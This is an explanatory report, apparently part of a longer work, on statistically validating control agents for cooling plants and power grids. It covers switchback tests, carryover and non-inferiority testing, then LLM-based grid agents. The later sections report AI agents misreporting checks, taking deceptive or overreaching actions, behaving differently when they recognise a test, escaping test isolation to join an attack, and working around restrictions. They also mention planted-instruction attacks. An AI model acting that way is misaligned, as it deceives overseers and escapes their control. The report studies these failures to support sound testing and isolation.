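Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, describe the same difficulty at ride-hailing firms. If a firm gives a new pricing algorithm to some of a city's drivers, their behaviour changes what the other drivers earn. Firms therefore switch the whole city between algorithms from one period to the next, which statisticians call a switchback test. The idea is much older. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, cite studies from 1938 and 1941 in which researchers alternated the diets of individual dairy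 cows.

### Drawing the schedule at random

In a switchback test of a cooling plant, testers might divide the calendar into one-day periods and decide at random which controller runs each one. Let each period last l hours, and suppose the testers discard the first b hours after each possible handover. With Y for the cost in an hour, Hu and Wager's basic estimator, arranged so that a saving is positive, is

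saving = Σ_I Y / [k_I (l − b)] − Σ_A Y / [k_A (l − b)]

Here Σ_I and Σ_A add up the remaining hours under the incumbent and the agent, and k_I and k_A are the numbers of periods under each. The formula gives the difference between two averages.

The random draw also lets testers judge whether the difference could be luck. Suppose a six-day test gives each controller three days, and the agent's three days are the cheapest. There are 20 ways to choose three days out of six, and only one picks the three cheapest. If the controllers were identical, the probability of this result would be 1 in 20, or 5%.

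Taking more readings within those six days would not make this test stronger. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out that a switchback can produce many observations from relatively few independent assignments. A reading every five minutes would give 1,728 observations, but there would still be only six assignments.

Strict alternation is a weak design by this standard. If testers choose only the first day's controller at random and alternate from then on, there are only two possible schedules, so a randomization test can't give a p-value below 50%, however long the test runs. Testers can still analyse the results if they make assumptions about how costs vary from day to day.

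The schedule should also stay secret until each handover. An agent with access to the schedule could empty a battery just before the incumbent took over at midnight, so the cost of recharging it would count against the incumbent. Staff might save awkward maintenance for the incumbent's days, or watch the plant more closely on the agent's. Even with a secret schedule, staff will usually know which controller is running, so testers should log every manual intervention.

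### Balancing weekdays and weather

A purely random schedule can favor one controller by chance. Suppose a plant costs €110,000 a day to run on weekdays and €80,000 a day on weekends, and two identical controllers get 14 days each over four weeks. If one of them gets six of the eight weekend days, it will average about €97,100 a day against €105,700 for the other, an apparent saving of 8%. The agent has about a one in ten chance of getting at least six weekend days.

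Blocking gives both controllers a similar mix of days. Testers group similar days and randomise within each group, for example by giving the agent one of every two Mondays, chosen at random. They can also group days by weather forecast before assigning the controller. Days within a group still differ, and testers can correct for some of that difference with a model of how cost depends on temperature.

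An operator with several separate plants can also switch them between the agent and the incumbent on different schedules. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) proposes designs that vary the assignment across time and units, though its units are items in online experiments. If the agent ran five of ten cooling plants each day, a heat wave would affect both controllers at once, and much of its effect on the comparison would cancel out. This works for plants in separate buildings, but not for neighbouring areas of one grid.

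Testers also need to track other changes made during the test. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) includes simultaneous interventions in its analysis of error. If staff clean the chillers halfway through a test, both controllers benefit on the later days, so testers should check that each controller ran on a similar share of the days before and after the cleaning.

### Carryover and the length of each period

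Carryover is the effect that one controller's actions still have after the other takes over. Hu and Wager give an example from ride-hailing. One dispatch program keeps drivers well placed for future requests, while another always sends the nearest driver. Just after a switch, the second program starts with the well-placed drivers the first one left, and the first starts with badly placed ones. A test that ignores carryover would therefore underestimate the first program's advantage.

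The same can happen in a cooling plant. Suppose that after each handover the plant's energy use drifts from one controller's level towards the other's, closing 63% of the remaining gap every two hours. If the controllers strictly alternate, the test would measure these shares of the true saving:

| Length of each period | Hours discarded after a handover | Share of the saving measured | Periods in 12 weeks |
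| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 hours | 0 | 24% | 504 |
| 4 hours | 2 | 59% | 504 |
| 1 day | 0 | 83% | 84 |
| 1 day | 2 | 93% | 84 |
| 1 day | 6 | 99% | 84 |
| 1 week | 0 | 98% | 12 |

Short periods give more assignments, but carryover from the previous controller contaminates most of the data. Week-long periods have almost no carryover, but with only 12 assignments, chance can strongly affect the result. One-day periods give enough assignments here, and discarding the first hours after each handover (a washout) limits the carryover. A building with heavy concrete floors might need longer periods.

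Hu and Wager calculate how carryover slows a test down, assuming that the effects of past actions decay exponentially while outside conditions such as weather can change in any way. Without a washout, the error shrinks no faster than T^(−1/3), where T is the length of the test, so halving it takes a test eight times as long. A suitable washout improves the rate to almost T^(−1/2), which reduces that factor to a little over four.

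This improvement requires the saving in the discarded hours to be similar to the saving in the rest. If every handover happens at 6 a.m. and the testers discard the next two hours, they never measure how either controller handles the morning start-up. Hu and Wager's solution relies on random assignment, which, unlike strict alternation, often gives the same controller two periods in a row. There is no handover between them, so the early hours of the second period are usable. Counting those hours roughly twice makes up for the early hours discarded elsewhere.

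Choosing the washout takes some judgement. Bojinov and colleagues assume that carryover ends after a fixed number of periods and suggest running a series of switchbacks to find that number. Engineers can also plot the difference between the controllers' results against the time since handover and see where it levels off.

Some effects are too slow for any practical washout period. For this reason, Luo and colleagues excluded the order in which the chillers start and stop from their live test. Engineers change that order only every few weeks, to share wear between machines. A daily switchback would also miss gradual damage to equipment or the loss of skills among operators who rarely run the plant themselves.

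### How many days a test needs

The length of a test depends on the saving to be detected, δ, and the day-to-day noise that remains after adjusting for weather and weekday, σ. For the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a saving that really exists, the number of days needed under each controller is

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

With noise of 15% and independent days, this gives:

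| True saving | Days per controller | Total length of the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 9 | 18 days |
| 10% | 35 | 10 weeks |
| 5% | 141 | 40 weeks |
| 2% | 882 | almost 5 years |

Halving the saving that the test must detect quadruples its length. Better adjustment can offset this increase. If a good weather model cuts the noise from 15% to 7.5%, detecting a 5% saving also takes only 35 days per controller.

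Correlation between days can lengthen or shorten the test, depending on the schedule. Suppose the noise on consecutive days has a correlation of 0.5, which fades steadily as days get further apart. If the agent runs for one long stretch and the incumbent for another, detecting a 10% saving takes about 106 days each, instead of the 35 needed if days were independent. If they alternate daily without carryover, it takes only about 12 days each, because neighbouring days share much of their noise. This is the main advantage of strict alternation, but its size depends on the assumed pattern of correlation.

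Serious events take far longer to compare. Suppose the incumbent has one a year and the agent would have two. The number of years needed under each controller is approximately

(1 + 2) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (2 − 1)² ≈ 24

With the two controllers taking turns, the test would last 47 years, so a switchback is practical only for savings and common breaches.

Testers will want to look at the results before the planned end, but each repeat of the analysis on a growing dataset adds to the probability of a false finding (Aswani, Krioukov and colleagues, 2012, *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes*). If two controllers are identical and testers check for significance at the 5% level at five evenly spaced times, the chance of at least one false finding is about 14%. Requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at every check brings that chance back to 5%.

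Testers can end the trial at any time if the agent causes harm, but they should stop early for a good result only once both controllers have operated under the conditions on the pilot's list.

### Three months of alternation at two chiller plants

Luo and colleagues ran live A/B tests of their cooling agent at the two sites described earlier, a university and a mixed commercial building. The controllers alternated daily for three months at each site. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on each day of the week once a fortnight. The team discarded data from the two hours after each handover.

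They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the hours in each group. The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

These are some of the best field results for a learned control agent. The incumbent was stronger than usual because engineers had tuned its rules while preparing the plants for the agent, so Luo and colleagues think the agent would probably save more against an average chiller plant's controller.

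The published results include no confidence interval. If the noise were 15% and each controller ran for 45 days, the interval around a 9% saving would be about 3% to 15%. The saving would be distinguishable from zero, but the difference between 9% and 13% could easily be due to chance.

The agent saved less when the weather was hot and the load was high, as in the earlier example of a spring pilot. Both tests ran in the changeable months between warm and cool weather, and Luo and colleagues say the variety of conditions made them more confident about the rest of the year. Hu and Wager are more cautious about switchbacks in general. They say a December test measures the effect in that December, and applying the result to July requires further assumptions.

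At one site, the estimated saving grew during the test. The team offers three possible reasons: the agent had more data to learn from, engineers fixed its software along the way, and autumn weather left more room for improvement. Because the agent also retrained every day, the result is an average over many versions, and the last one had been tested for much less than three months.

Matching hours by load could itself introduce bias if the agent affects the load. Suppose the agent supplied slightly warmer water, so the building absorbed less cooling. Some of the agent's hours would then move into a lower-load group and be compared with hours when the incumbent also used less energy, so the comparison would miss part of the agent's effect. Matching by outdoor temperature avoids this problem because neither controller affects the weather.

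### One house and three controllers

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compares two advanced controllers with ordinary operation at a constant thermostat setting in an occupied house in Indiana. One controller used model predictive control, and the other was a learned agent that kept adapting to the house. Each adjusted the thermostat of the same heat pump for about a month.

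The model predictive controller alternated with ordinary operation during the winter of 2022–23, but the learned agent ran without alternating in January and February 2025. The learned agent's result is therefore a sequential comparison rather than a randomised switchback, and any change in the house or its occupants over those two years could have affected it.

To adjust for weather, Mulayim and colleagues fitted a straight line to daily energy use against outdoor temperature for each controller. Energy use rose by 5.25 kWh for each degree Celsius of colder weather in ordinary operation, but by only 4.14 kWh under the learned agent. They then repeated the analysis using the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, which removes any saving that came from keeping the house cooler:

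| | Ordinary operation | Model predictive control | Learned agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Days analysed | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9°C | 19.1°C | 18.3°C |
| Saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature (95% interval) | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.3) |
| Saving, adjusted for indoor temperature too (95% interval) | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |
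| Occupants predicted to be dissatisfied | 7% | 10% | 14% |

The learned agent's saving was less than half as large in the second analysis, and the ranking of the two controllers reversed, although the difference between them was not statistically significant in either analysis. The occupants reported discomfort three times during the learned agent's month. The first report came on the agent's second day, when the house grew cold before the agent adapted. When they made the other two reports, the house was at 18°C, the temperature they had said they wanted at that hour.

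The analysis also left out days with communication failures or less than 20 hours of operation. Failures of outside software or measurements interrupted the learned agent five times, for a total of about seven days. Leaving those days out makes sense for estimating how efficiently the agent runs the heat pump, but an owner deciding whether to buy the agent would want to know about the interruptions.

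### Before-and-after estimates compared with random switching

Building engineers call the process of estimating savings "measurement and verification". The usual method compares energy use before and after a change. Gondian and Thiery (2026), in *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings*, explain how it works. Analysts fit a model f to energy use during the year before the change, using conditions X_d such as temperature and sunshine on day d. They then use it to predict what the building would have consumed in the following year without the change:

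saving = Σ_d [f(X_d) − E_d]

where E_d is the energy that the building actually used. Anything else that changes between the two years, such as a new tenant, ends up in the estimate. The reported uncertainty may also be too small. Gondian and Thiery cite a 2019 study of real commercial buildings in which the best method's 95% intervals contained the true annual consumption only 71% of the time. The buildings themselves may have changed during that study, which would make the methods look worse than they were. On simulated buildings, where nothing else changed, Gondian and Thiery's own method gave consistent intervals.

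Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have developed a randomised method for evaluating controls that staff can easily switch on and off. The Center for the Built Environment's *Novel M&V* (2024) describes the first version. It assigns the old or new strategy at random within blocks and repeatedly checks the results against stopping criteria set in advance. The team used it to estimate the savings from a software company's control strategy in a Chicago building, and found it faster and more accurate than existing methods.

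A larger Berkeley study, *Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits*, tested randomised switching between control strategies on two years of hourly energy data from 639 commercial buildings. Randomisation improved accuracy by a median of 74% over the before-and-after method, and the test typically took 36 weeks instead of 104. Its estimates also stayed much closer to the true saving when something unrelated changed, such as occupancy, because the change affected the days of both alternating strategies but only one side of a before-and-after comparison.

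The researchers used energy data from real buildings but simulated the new control strategy. They calculated the effect of a virtual change to the chilled-water temperature, so they knew the true saving. This is strong evidence that random switching handles the irregular energy use of real buildings better. It is weaker evidence about the practical difficulties of a live test, such as failed handovers or carryover that differs from what the researchers assumed.

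### Voltage tests on local power grids

Power companies already run a simple version of this test. Under conservation voltage reduction, a utility supplies customers at the lower end of the permitted voltage range, because some equipment then uses less energy. Slides from Iowa State University give the standard measure of its effect:

CVR factor = percentage change in energy / percentage change in voltage

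A utility can measure the effect of reducing voltage by comparing two similar feeders, the lines that supply a local area, with the voltage reduced on only one, or by comparing reduced and normal voltage on the same feeder. *Conservation Voltage Reduction and Volt-VAR Optimization*, a review of US programmes, finds that utilities commonly apply the reduction every other day. NB Power, a Canadian utility, likewise sorts the data in its *conservation voltage reduction final report* into days with the reduction on and days with it off.

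The savings are small, so the tests need low noise to detect them. With a CVR factor of 0.8, lowering the voltage by 3% saves 2.4% of energy. If a feeder's daily use varies by 4% after adjustment for weather, detecting that saving takes about 44 days at each voltage. The analysis can matter as much as the number of days. T&D World's *Standardizing Conservation Voltage Reduction Verification* warns that even the smallest variations in data or method can produce vastly different CVR factors.

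Carryover can exaggerate a saving in these tests. An electric heater draws less power at a lower voltage, but its thermostat keeps it on for longer. A test that changed the voltage every few minutes would record the drop in power and miss much of the extra running time.

Voltage tests show that utilities can alternate settings on a live network for months. However, these tests compare two settings that engineers chose in advance and can quickly reverse. Alternating two controllers on a transmission grid would be riskier, because they might use different substation layouts, and each handover could then require several switching actions. For the line A agent, the operator would probably schedule handovers at night, when flows are low, and run an N-1 calculation on every intermediate layout.

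### Choosing a fair incumbent

An agent can beat a neglected controller without being very good. Suppose a plant costs €100,000 a month to run under its old rules, €92,000 under the same rules after a week of tuning, and €85,000 under the agent. The agent saves 15% compared with the old rules, but only 7.6% compared with the tuned ones. If the owner could have the rules tuned anyway, the relevant saving is 7.6%, and with 15% noise, detecting it takes 61 days per controller instead of 16.

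Tests of new controllers often involve repairs, better sensors and closer attention from engineers. The incumbent should receive all of these too, as it partly did in the tests by Luo and colleagues. Alternating between the old rules, the tuned rules and the agent on different days can separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the agent.

Testers should also check whether a simple rule could copy what the agent does. Luo and colleagues found that the incumbent kept the water leaving the cooling towers at a fixed target temperature, while the agent usually chose a lower one. This increased the towers' energy use but reduced the chillers' by more. An engineer could also lower the target in the incumbent's rules. Any saving the agent still made over those rules would have to come from its more complicated decisions.

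Both controllers need to be given the same task as well as the same equipment. Aswani and colleagues give the example of two controllers that are identical except that one turns the heating and cooling off at night. That controller uses much less energy, but only because it provides less comfort. They recommend giving both controllers the same target temperatures, permitted deviations and airflow limits. In the Indiana house, ordinary operation kept the rooms at 19.9°C on average, although the occupants' preferred temperatures averaged 19.5°C. A cheap thermostat programmed for cooler nights might have achieved part of the saving.

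A fair comparison on a power grid would give both controllers the same N-1 requirement, forecasts, reserves and authority to act. If the agent could switch substations and the incumbent could only redispatch generation, the test would mainly measure the value of switching.

Finally, the saving has to cover the cost of the agent. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up their learned agent in another house would take an engineer about six days. Even one day could cost more than $1,000, which is several years of savings for a typical home.

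### Testing whether the agent is at least as safe

Luo and colleagues report that their agent stayed within its limits at a "comparable rate" to the incumbent. Aswani and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in comfort between a learning-based controller and a building's default one. Both trials were short, so neither result shows that the new controller performed as well as the incumbent.

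Ruling out a breach rate that is worse by more than a margin M takes a non-inferiority test. If d is the agent's breach rate minus the incumbent's, and SE is the standard error of d, the agent passes at the usual one-sided 5% level when

d + 1.645 × SE < M

Suppose each controller runs for 50 days and breaches a temperature limit on five of them. The observed difference in breach rates is zero, but its standard error is 6 percentage points, so the upper bound is about 10 points. The agent's true breach rate could therefore be 20% of days, compared with 10% for the incumbent. If the test allows a margin of 5 points, an agent exactly as safe as the incumbent would need about 445 days under each controller for an 80% chance of passing.

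Testers can shorten an A/B test by measuring more than whether a breach occurred. They can record how many minutes the temperature spent above the limit, or how close it came to the limit each day, which is useful even on days without a breach. These measures can still miss a controller that usually stays well within its limits but occasionally fails badly, so testers should report the worst days separately.

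The margin should depend on the consequences of a breach. For a transformer, engineers could calculate how much extra overheating would shorten its life by an unacceptable amount. For an office, the owner could judge how many more warm afternoons the tenants would tolerate. Testers should set the margin before the trial, because afterwards they could easily choose one that the agent already meets.

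A badly run non-inferiority test is easier for the agent to pass because carryover usually makes the two controllers look more alike, whereas in a test for savings this counts against the agent. With four-hour periods and no washout, as in the earlier table, a real increase of 4 percentage points in the breach rate could appear as an increase of only 1 point. Takeovers by the incumbent also hide the difference, so testers should count each one as a failure of the agent.

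Repeated replacements can also lower the standard. If the original controller breaches a limit on 2% of days, and each of five successive agents can pass its test with a breach rate up to 1 percentage point higher than that of the system it replaces, the fifth could breach the limit on 7% of days. Owners can prevent this by comparing every new agent with the original controller's record or with a fixed maximum breach rate.

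## Validating agents built on large language models

Most of the agents described so far receive a fixed list of measurements and return a setting or a switching action. An agent built on a large language model works through text. An engineer might ask it, "Can we take line B out for repairs tomorrow?" The model picks a program to run, such as a power-flow solver, writes the inputs, reads the result, decides whether to run anything else, and writes a report or proposes an action. The solver calculates the power flows, but the agent may load yesterday's grid layout, test the wrong line, or misreport the result.

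The model's output is partly random, so the same request can lead to different tool calls on different days. The agent's behavior also depends on its instructions, and text in any document it reads can act as an instruction. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, explains that language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. It cites a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which planted instructions succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4 about a quarter of the time. Models newer than GPT-4 may resist better, but testers should still include outage requests with a stray or hostile sentence in the comments field.

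### What Argonne measured with GridMind

In GridMind, a research prototype from Argonne National Laboratory, a planner reads the engineer's request and passes it to a specialist agent. One specialist solves AC optimal power flow, which means finding the cheapest generator outputs that satisfy the full alternating-current equations and the grid's limits. Another carries out the N-1 check. Both get their numbers from an ordinary power-system program, and a shared record stores the latest solution and every change to the grid.

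Argonne's researchers tested GridMind with six language models on standard research networks. On the 118-node network, all six solved the optimal power flow every time. The researchers then asked each model for the five most critical outages. Five models gave the same list and a maximum overload of 137%, while GPT-5 Mini replaced one item and gave 165%. The team had no reference answer for this task and attributed the difference to the models' design and training. But the network has only 186 lines and transformers, so a short script could have simulated every outage and ranked them by a stated rule. That ranking would have been stronger evidence than agreement among five models that share the same tools and prompts.

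A sample session in the paper shows why "solved" needs a strict definition. The agent reported that the optimal power flow had converged well, with no violations, but total demand was 4,242 MW and generation only 3,868 MW. A grid can't run with 374 MW missing, so either the solution or the totals were wrong. The agent pointed out the gap and suggested checking the data. The contingency agent then ran all 186 outages on the same case, repeated the warning, and still reported "robust thermal margins" and recommended new voltage equipment. It found no overloads, although the results table for this network gives 137% for the same five outages.

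Kibaek Kim, one of GridMind's developers, told Argonne National Laboratory's news service that all of GridMind's numerical results come from trusted tools and that the system verifies them before the user sees them. This protects against invented numbers, but a trusted solver still returns a precise answer to a badly posed problem. A safer design would not start the N-1 check until the totals balanced.

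### Correct numbers in a wrong report

*AgentiGrid* (Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar agent on a 10,000-node network. The agent had to simulate short circuits, in some sessions after adding a 100 MW load, and report whether the grid stayed stable and its voltages recovered. A person ran the same studies with the same software, so any difference had to come from the agent. In 120 sessions with four language models, every command and verdict was correct.

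The team also traced each number in the agents' reports back to a computed value. They could trace between 94% and 100% of the numbers, depending on the model, and most of the rest were correct values that the log had not stored. But two reports gave the lowest voltage on the network, 96.3% of normal, as the starting voltage of the node under study. That node had started at 109.6% and fallen to 93.7% when the load was added, so the reports understated the drop as 2.6 percentage points instead of 15.9. Number tracing cannot catch this error, because 96.3% was a real result for a different node. A checker has to compare the whole claim, including the place, time and unit, with the solver's output.

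The perfect verdicts are also less informative than they look, because every fault study ended with a stable grid whose final voltages were slightly too high. A fair test of whether the agent can tell safe faults from dangerous ones needs many of each.

Errors can also enter before the solver runs. *PFAgent* (2026), which describes another power-flow assistant, cites evidence that general-purpose models silently alter network specifications when they write code for simple studies. If an agent entered line A's limit as 550 MW instead of 500 MW, the study would miss the 540 MW overload even if every later calculation were correct.

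### PowerAgentBench-SS and its hidden evaluator

Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, designed a benchmark that scores the agent's work as well as its final answer. A test runs as follows:

1. The agent receives a public case: the grid's lines, generators and limits, its present flows, and the actions it may take.
2. It calls a fixed set of tools by writing structured commands. A program between the agent and the tools rejects invalid commands and logs every call and result.
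3. Each exact check of an outage uses up part of a validation budget, so the agent has to decide which outages deserve one.
4. The agent submits a ranked list of dangerous outages and, if it wishes, a remedy.
5. A hidden evaluator recomputes the physics, applies the remedy to the grid and compares the agent's claims with the log.

The log is important because an agent can write that it checked something when it did not. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in June that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or to appear to. In PowerAgentBench-SS, a dangerous outage counts as found only if the agent both checked it with the solver and reported it. The penalty for missing such outages is

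false-safe rate = dangerous outages not both checked and reported / all dangerous outages

Suppose a grid has ten dangerous outages and the agent reports seven but checked only five of those seven. Its false-safe rate is 50%, even though it reported 70% of the dangerous outages. A second version of the penalty weights each missed outage by its severity, so missing one regional collapse can count for more than missing several slight overloads.

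The pilot used a 39-node network with 46 lines and transformers, which gives 1,035 possible pairs of failures (N-2). Each agent could check 80 pairs and report 20. Mylonas and colleagues ran language models and simple scripts on eight variants of the network with slightly different demand and generation:

| Agent | Pairs checked | Of the 20 worst pairs, number checked and reported | Severity of the worst pair checked, relative to the true worst |
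| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Script: pairs of heavily loaded lines first | 80 | 10.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 6.0 | 96% |
| Script: mixture of three rankings | 80 | 4.5 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 1.6 | 90% |
| Random choice | 80 | 1.6 | 93% |
| Command-R | 19 | 0.4 | 96% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28 | 0.3 | 83% |

The best language model found fewer of the worst pairs than a script that starts with the busiest lines. Qwen3.5 did no better than chance at finding the 20 worst pairs because it followed one of the supplied ranking tools, which also did no better than chance. Command-R checked an average of 2.6 of the 20 worst pairs but submitted a report in only one of the eight cases. None of the language models tried a remedy, although one script used redispatch to reduce the average severity of the worst pairs by about 8%.

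GPT-5.5's results had a standard deviation of 4.3 pairs across the eight variants, compared with 0.5 for the best script. The script's steady score suggests that the variants were about equally hard, so most of GPT-5.5's variation probably came from its choices. Repeating each variant several times would show whether those choices were random or depended on small changes in the case.

The pilot is a poor test of false-safe errors, though. It counts 52 pairs as dangerous but lets an agent report only 20, so even a perfect agent would have a false-safe rate of 62%, and the published tables omit this rate. The pilot also uses only the DC approximation, so its evaluator would not detect a danger like the overvoltage that blacked out Spain and Portugal.

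A hidden evaluator can be wrong. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) reports such a case among 41 types of engineering task. Three different agents located a fault in the same section of a line, but the evaluator marked them all wrong because it had misplaced the fault by one node. The benchmark's internal checks had passed because the reference solution used the same code. Trashchenkov now treats a failure shared by every agent as a reason to inspect the test. On a hard task, however, all the agents may have made the same mistake, so someone has to recompute the answer separately.

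### Bad outcomes behind a perfect median

Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026), in *FLARE*, tested agents on restoring power after a fault on a local grid. The agent requests measurements and customer reports, some of them wrong or missing, and then operates switches to reconnect customers. The benchmark scores its performance as regret:

regret = (agent's cost − best known cost) / (cost of doing nothing − best known cost)

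Cost is the energy that customers go without, with more weight on important loads. If doing nothing costs 100, the best plan costs 20 and the agent's plan costs 28, the agent's regret is (28 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 0.1.

All five models had a median regret of zero, so each matched the best known plan in at least half of the episodes. But in the worst 5% of episodes, regret was at least 0.81 for the best model and reached 1 for two others. A regret of 1 means the customers would have been no worse off if the agent had done nothing. When the measurements were noisy, two conventional methods had lower average regret than any of the language models.

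A separate program checked every switch closure against the simulated grid before it took effect. The program and its rules for other switching actions rejected 15,706 proposals, 96.4% of which would have broken a physical limit. The checking program kept every unsafe action from reaching the grid, but, like Malik's shield, it had perfect information about the simulated grid.

The models in this study were small, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, and the strongest models of late 2026 might do much better. Small models still matter because, as Trashchenkov notes, cost and data rules often lead organisations to use models they can run themselves.

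### Repeated runs and fixed versions

One successful run is weak evidence that an agent will succeed again, because it may act differently next time. In *PowerAgentBench-Dyn*, Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues (2026) ran each of six models ten times on a task that involved ranking ten short circuits, simulating the worst three and testing remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in all ten runs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, Claude Haiku 4.5 in seven, and a small Qwen model in none. Most of the failures by Haiku and Qwen came from trouble operating the simulator rather than from misjudging the short circuits.

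Ten runs are enough to reject the Qwen model but not to rank the leading models. A model that succeeds in all ten runs could still have a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence, and the difference between seven and ten successes could be due to chance. The 120 correct sessions in the test by Tsybina and colleagues lower that limit to about 2.5%, but only for the three tasks they repeated.

Testers need many cases as well as many runs of each. Suppose an agent fails in 10% of all runs. If it fails at random, running it three times on each case and taking the majority answer cuts the failure rate to 2.8%. If it always fails on the same tenth of the cases, voting makes no difference, and those may well be the unusual cases that matter most in an emergency.

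Engineers can't always turn off a model's randomness. A setting called "temperature" controls how randomly the model picks its words. Akinpelu, Abbas and colleagues (2026) set it to zero in *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?*, but Tsybina and colleagues had to set it to one because one of their models supported no other value.

The software around the model can matter as much as the model. Trashchenkov ran the model GLM-4.6 inside two agent programs and got average scores of 0.78 and 0.44 on the same tasks. When Subrahmanyam and Choudhary removed the explanation of the restoration procedure from the instructions and left only the command format, one small model's regret rose by 0.67 while another's fell by 0.05. A tested version therefore has to include the model, its settings, the instructions, the tools, the agent program and any documents the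 agent can search. The owner should record all of these and block unapproved changes to them.

Keeping the model unchanged is difficult when an outside company hosts it. Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues list updates to hosted models as one reason an agent's actions can change while the task stays the same. An owner can run a model on its own computers, or require the supplier to keep a named version available and give notice before withdrawing it.

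Every change then calls for a retest. *Grid-Mind* (2026) tests a grid-connection agent, unrelated to Argonne's, on a set of 56 scenarios, and the agent passed 49 in the latest run. An updated agent that passed 52 would look like an improvement, but it might have fixed six old failures and introduced three new ones. Testers should compare the versions case by case and reject the update if a new failure is dangerous. They also need fresh cases, because published ones may be in a model's training data. Trashchenkov's benchmark therefore generates new cases from a secret number. Once an update passes, the owner can run it in shadow operation beside the approved version before switching over.

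### Agents that recognise a test

All these tests depend on the agent behaving the same way when the work is real. It might not if the model can recognise that it is in a test, an ability called evaluation awareness. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model often stated outright that it was in a test, and did so in all three scenarios of a test suite that included an attempted murder. Anthropic withheld the full results because it did not trust them to show how the model would behave in real situations of that kind.

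A later model, Claude Opus 4.6, also behaved differently when it suspected a test. According to the financial site Upstox, Anthropic found a "moderate effect", with the model generally following safety expectations more closely. Anthropic, which was assessing its own product, argued that better tests, tools for examining the model's internal workings and data from pilot use still allowed it to find important problems.

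These results come from dramatic invented stories, and a routine grid study gives a model less reason to be suspicious. But a model could easily recognise the standard networks used in GridMind's tests and PowerAgentBench-SS. The worry for a utility is that an agent may check every outage carefully on a research network but skip some checks in service. Testers can make a test harder to tell apart from real service by using the utility's own network, real request forms and ordinary workloads.

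Testers can also compare the agent's logs from testing and live service. Suppose it runs an N-1 calculation before declaring an outage safe in 98% of 200 test requests, but in only 80% of 500 live ones. That gap is far too large to be chance, but the live requests may differ from the test requests. Testers can find out by replaying the same live requests, with the same data, in the test environment. If the agent then runs the calculation for 98% of them, its behaviour depends on the setting, and the earlier test scores overstate how reliably it checks outages in service.

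### Agents that act outside the test

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as part of a test. Anthropic assessed a series of cybersecurity incidents and found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. This could be the more dangerous error for a grid agent, because one that mistakes a live substation for a simulated one might try a switching action just to see what happens.

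Two reports from 2026, neither about grid-control agents, show that agents sometimes act beyond their evaluations. In August, METR (2026) reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to be isolated from one another in a cybersecurity test, had found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

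These agents had skills and tasks that a grid agent would not need, so the reports do not show how often a grid agent would do something similar. But they show that telling an agent to stay inside the test does not reliably keep it there. Trashchenkov makes the same point about scoring, arguing that the agent must have no route to the evaluator because nothing forces it to obey a rule against looking.

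A utility should therefore test its agent on computers with no connection to live control systems, no working passwords for them and no general internet access. The answers and scoring program should be on a separate machine. Engineers should also try to break the isolation before the agent runs, since set-up mistakes are common. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a review of recent tests, which found that models had exploited several such mistakes, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic has since added a program that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

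Shadow operation needs live data, so the agent can no longer be completely isolated. A one-way link can carry measurements to the agent without carrying anything back, and a separate system that the agent cannot edit can keep the log. When the agent gains authority to act, the separate system that enforces the pilot's bounds has to work whether or not the agent identifies its environment correctly.

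## Independent third-party validation

Third-party validation is testing or review by a body that neither built the agent nor profits from its approval. The people who build a control agent often test it too. Luo and colleagues ran the live trials of their own chiller agent, and Malik both designed and tested the safety shield for grid agents. This is normal in research, but an owner about to give an agent control of a plant has reason to want results from someone else.

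A developer's choices can mislead even when every published figure is correctly reported. Suppose a company runs ten pilots of an agent that saves 10% at every site, but the measured savings vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the company publishes only its best three pilots, they will show an average saving of about 15%. Comparing the agent with a badly tuned incumbent, measuring only in a mild season or leaving the pumps out of the energy total could also inflate the figure. An outside tester can prevent this by fixing the sites, period, baseline and metric before anyone sees a result.

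Buyers can seldom make the correction themselves. In *A Field Evaluation of Cloud-Based Predictive HVAC Control Software*, Gilliland describes a market in which vendors kept their algorithms secret and few independent evaluations existed. Customers had the same problem in the early 2000s, when companies sold "power conditioning" boxes with big promises and little data. Some of the boxes worked, but so many customers bought useless ones that the California utility PG&E published a warning.

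### Technical, managerial and financial independence

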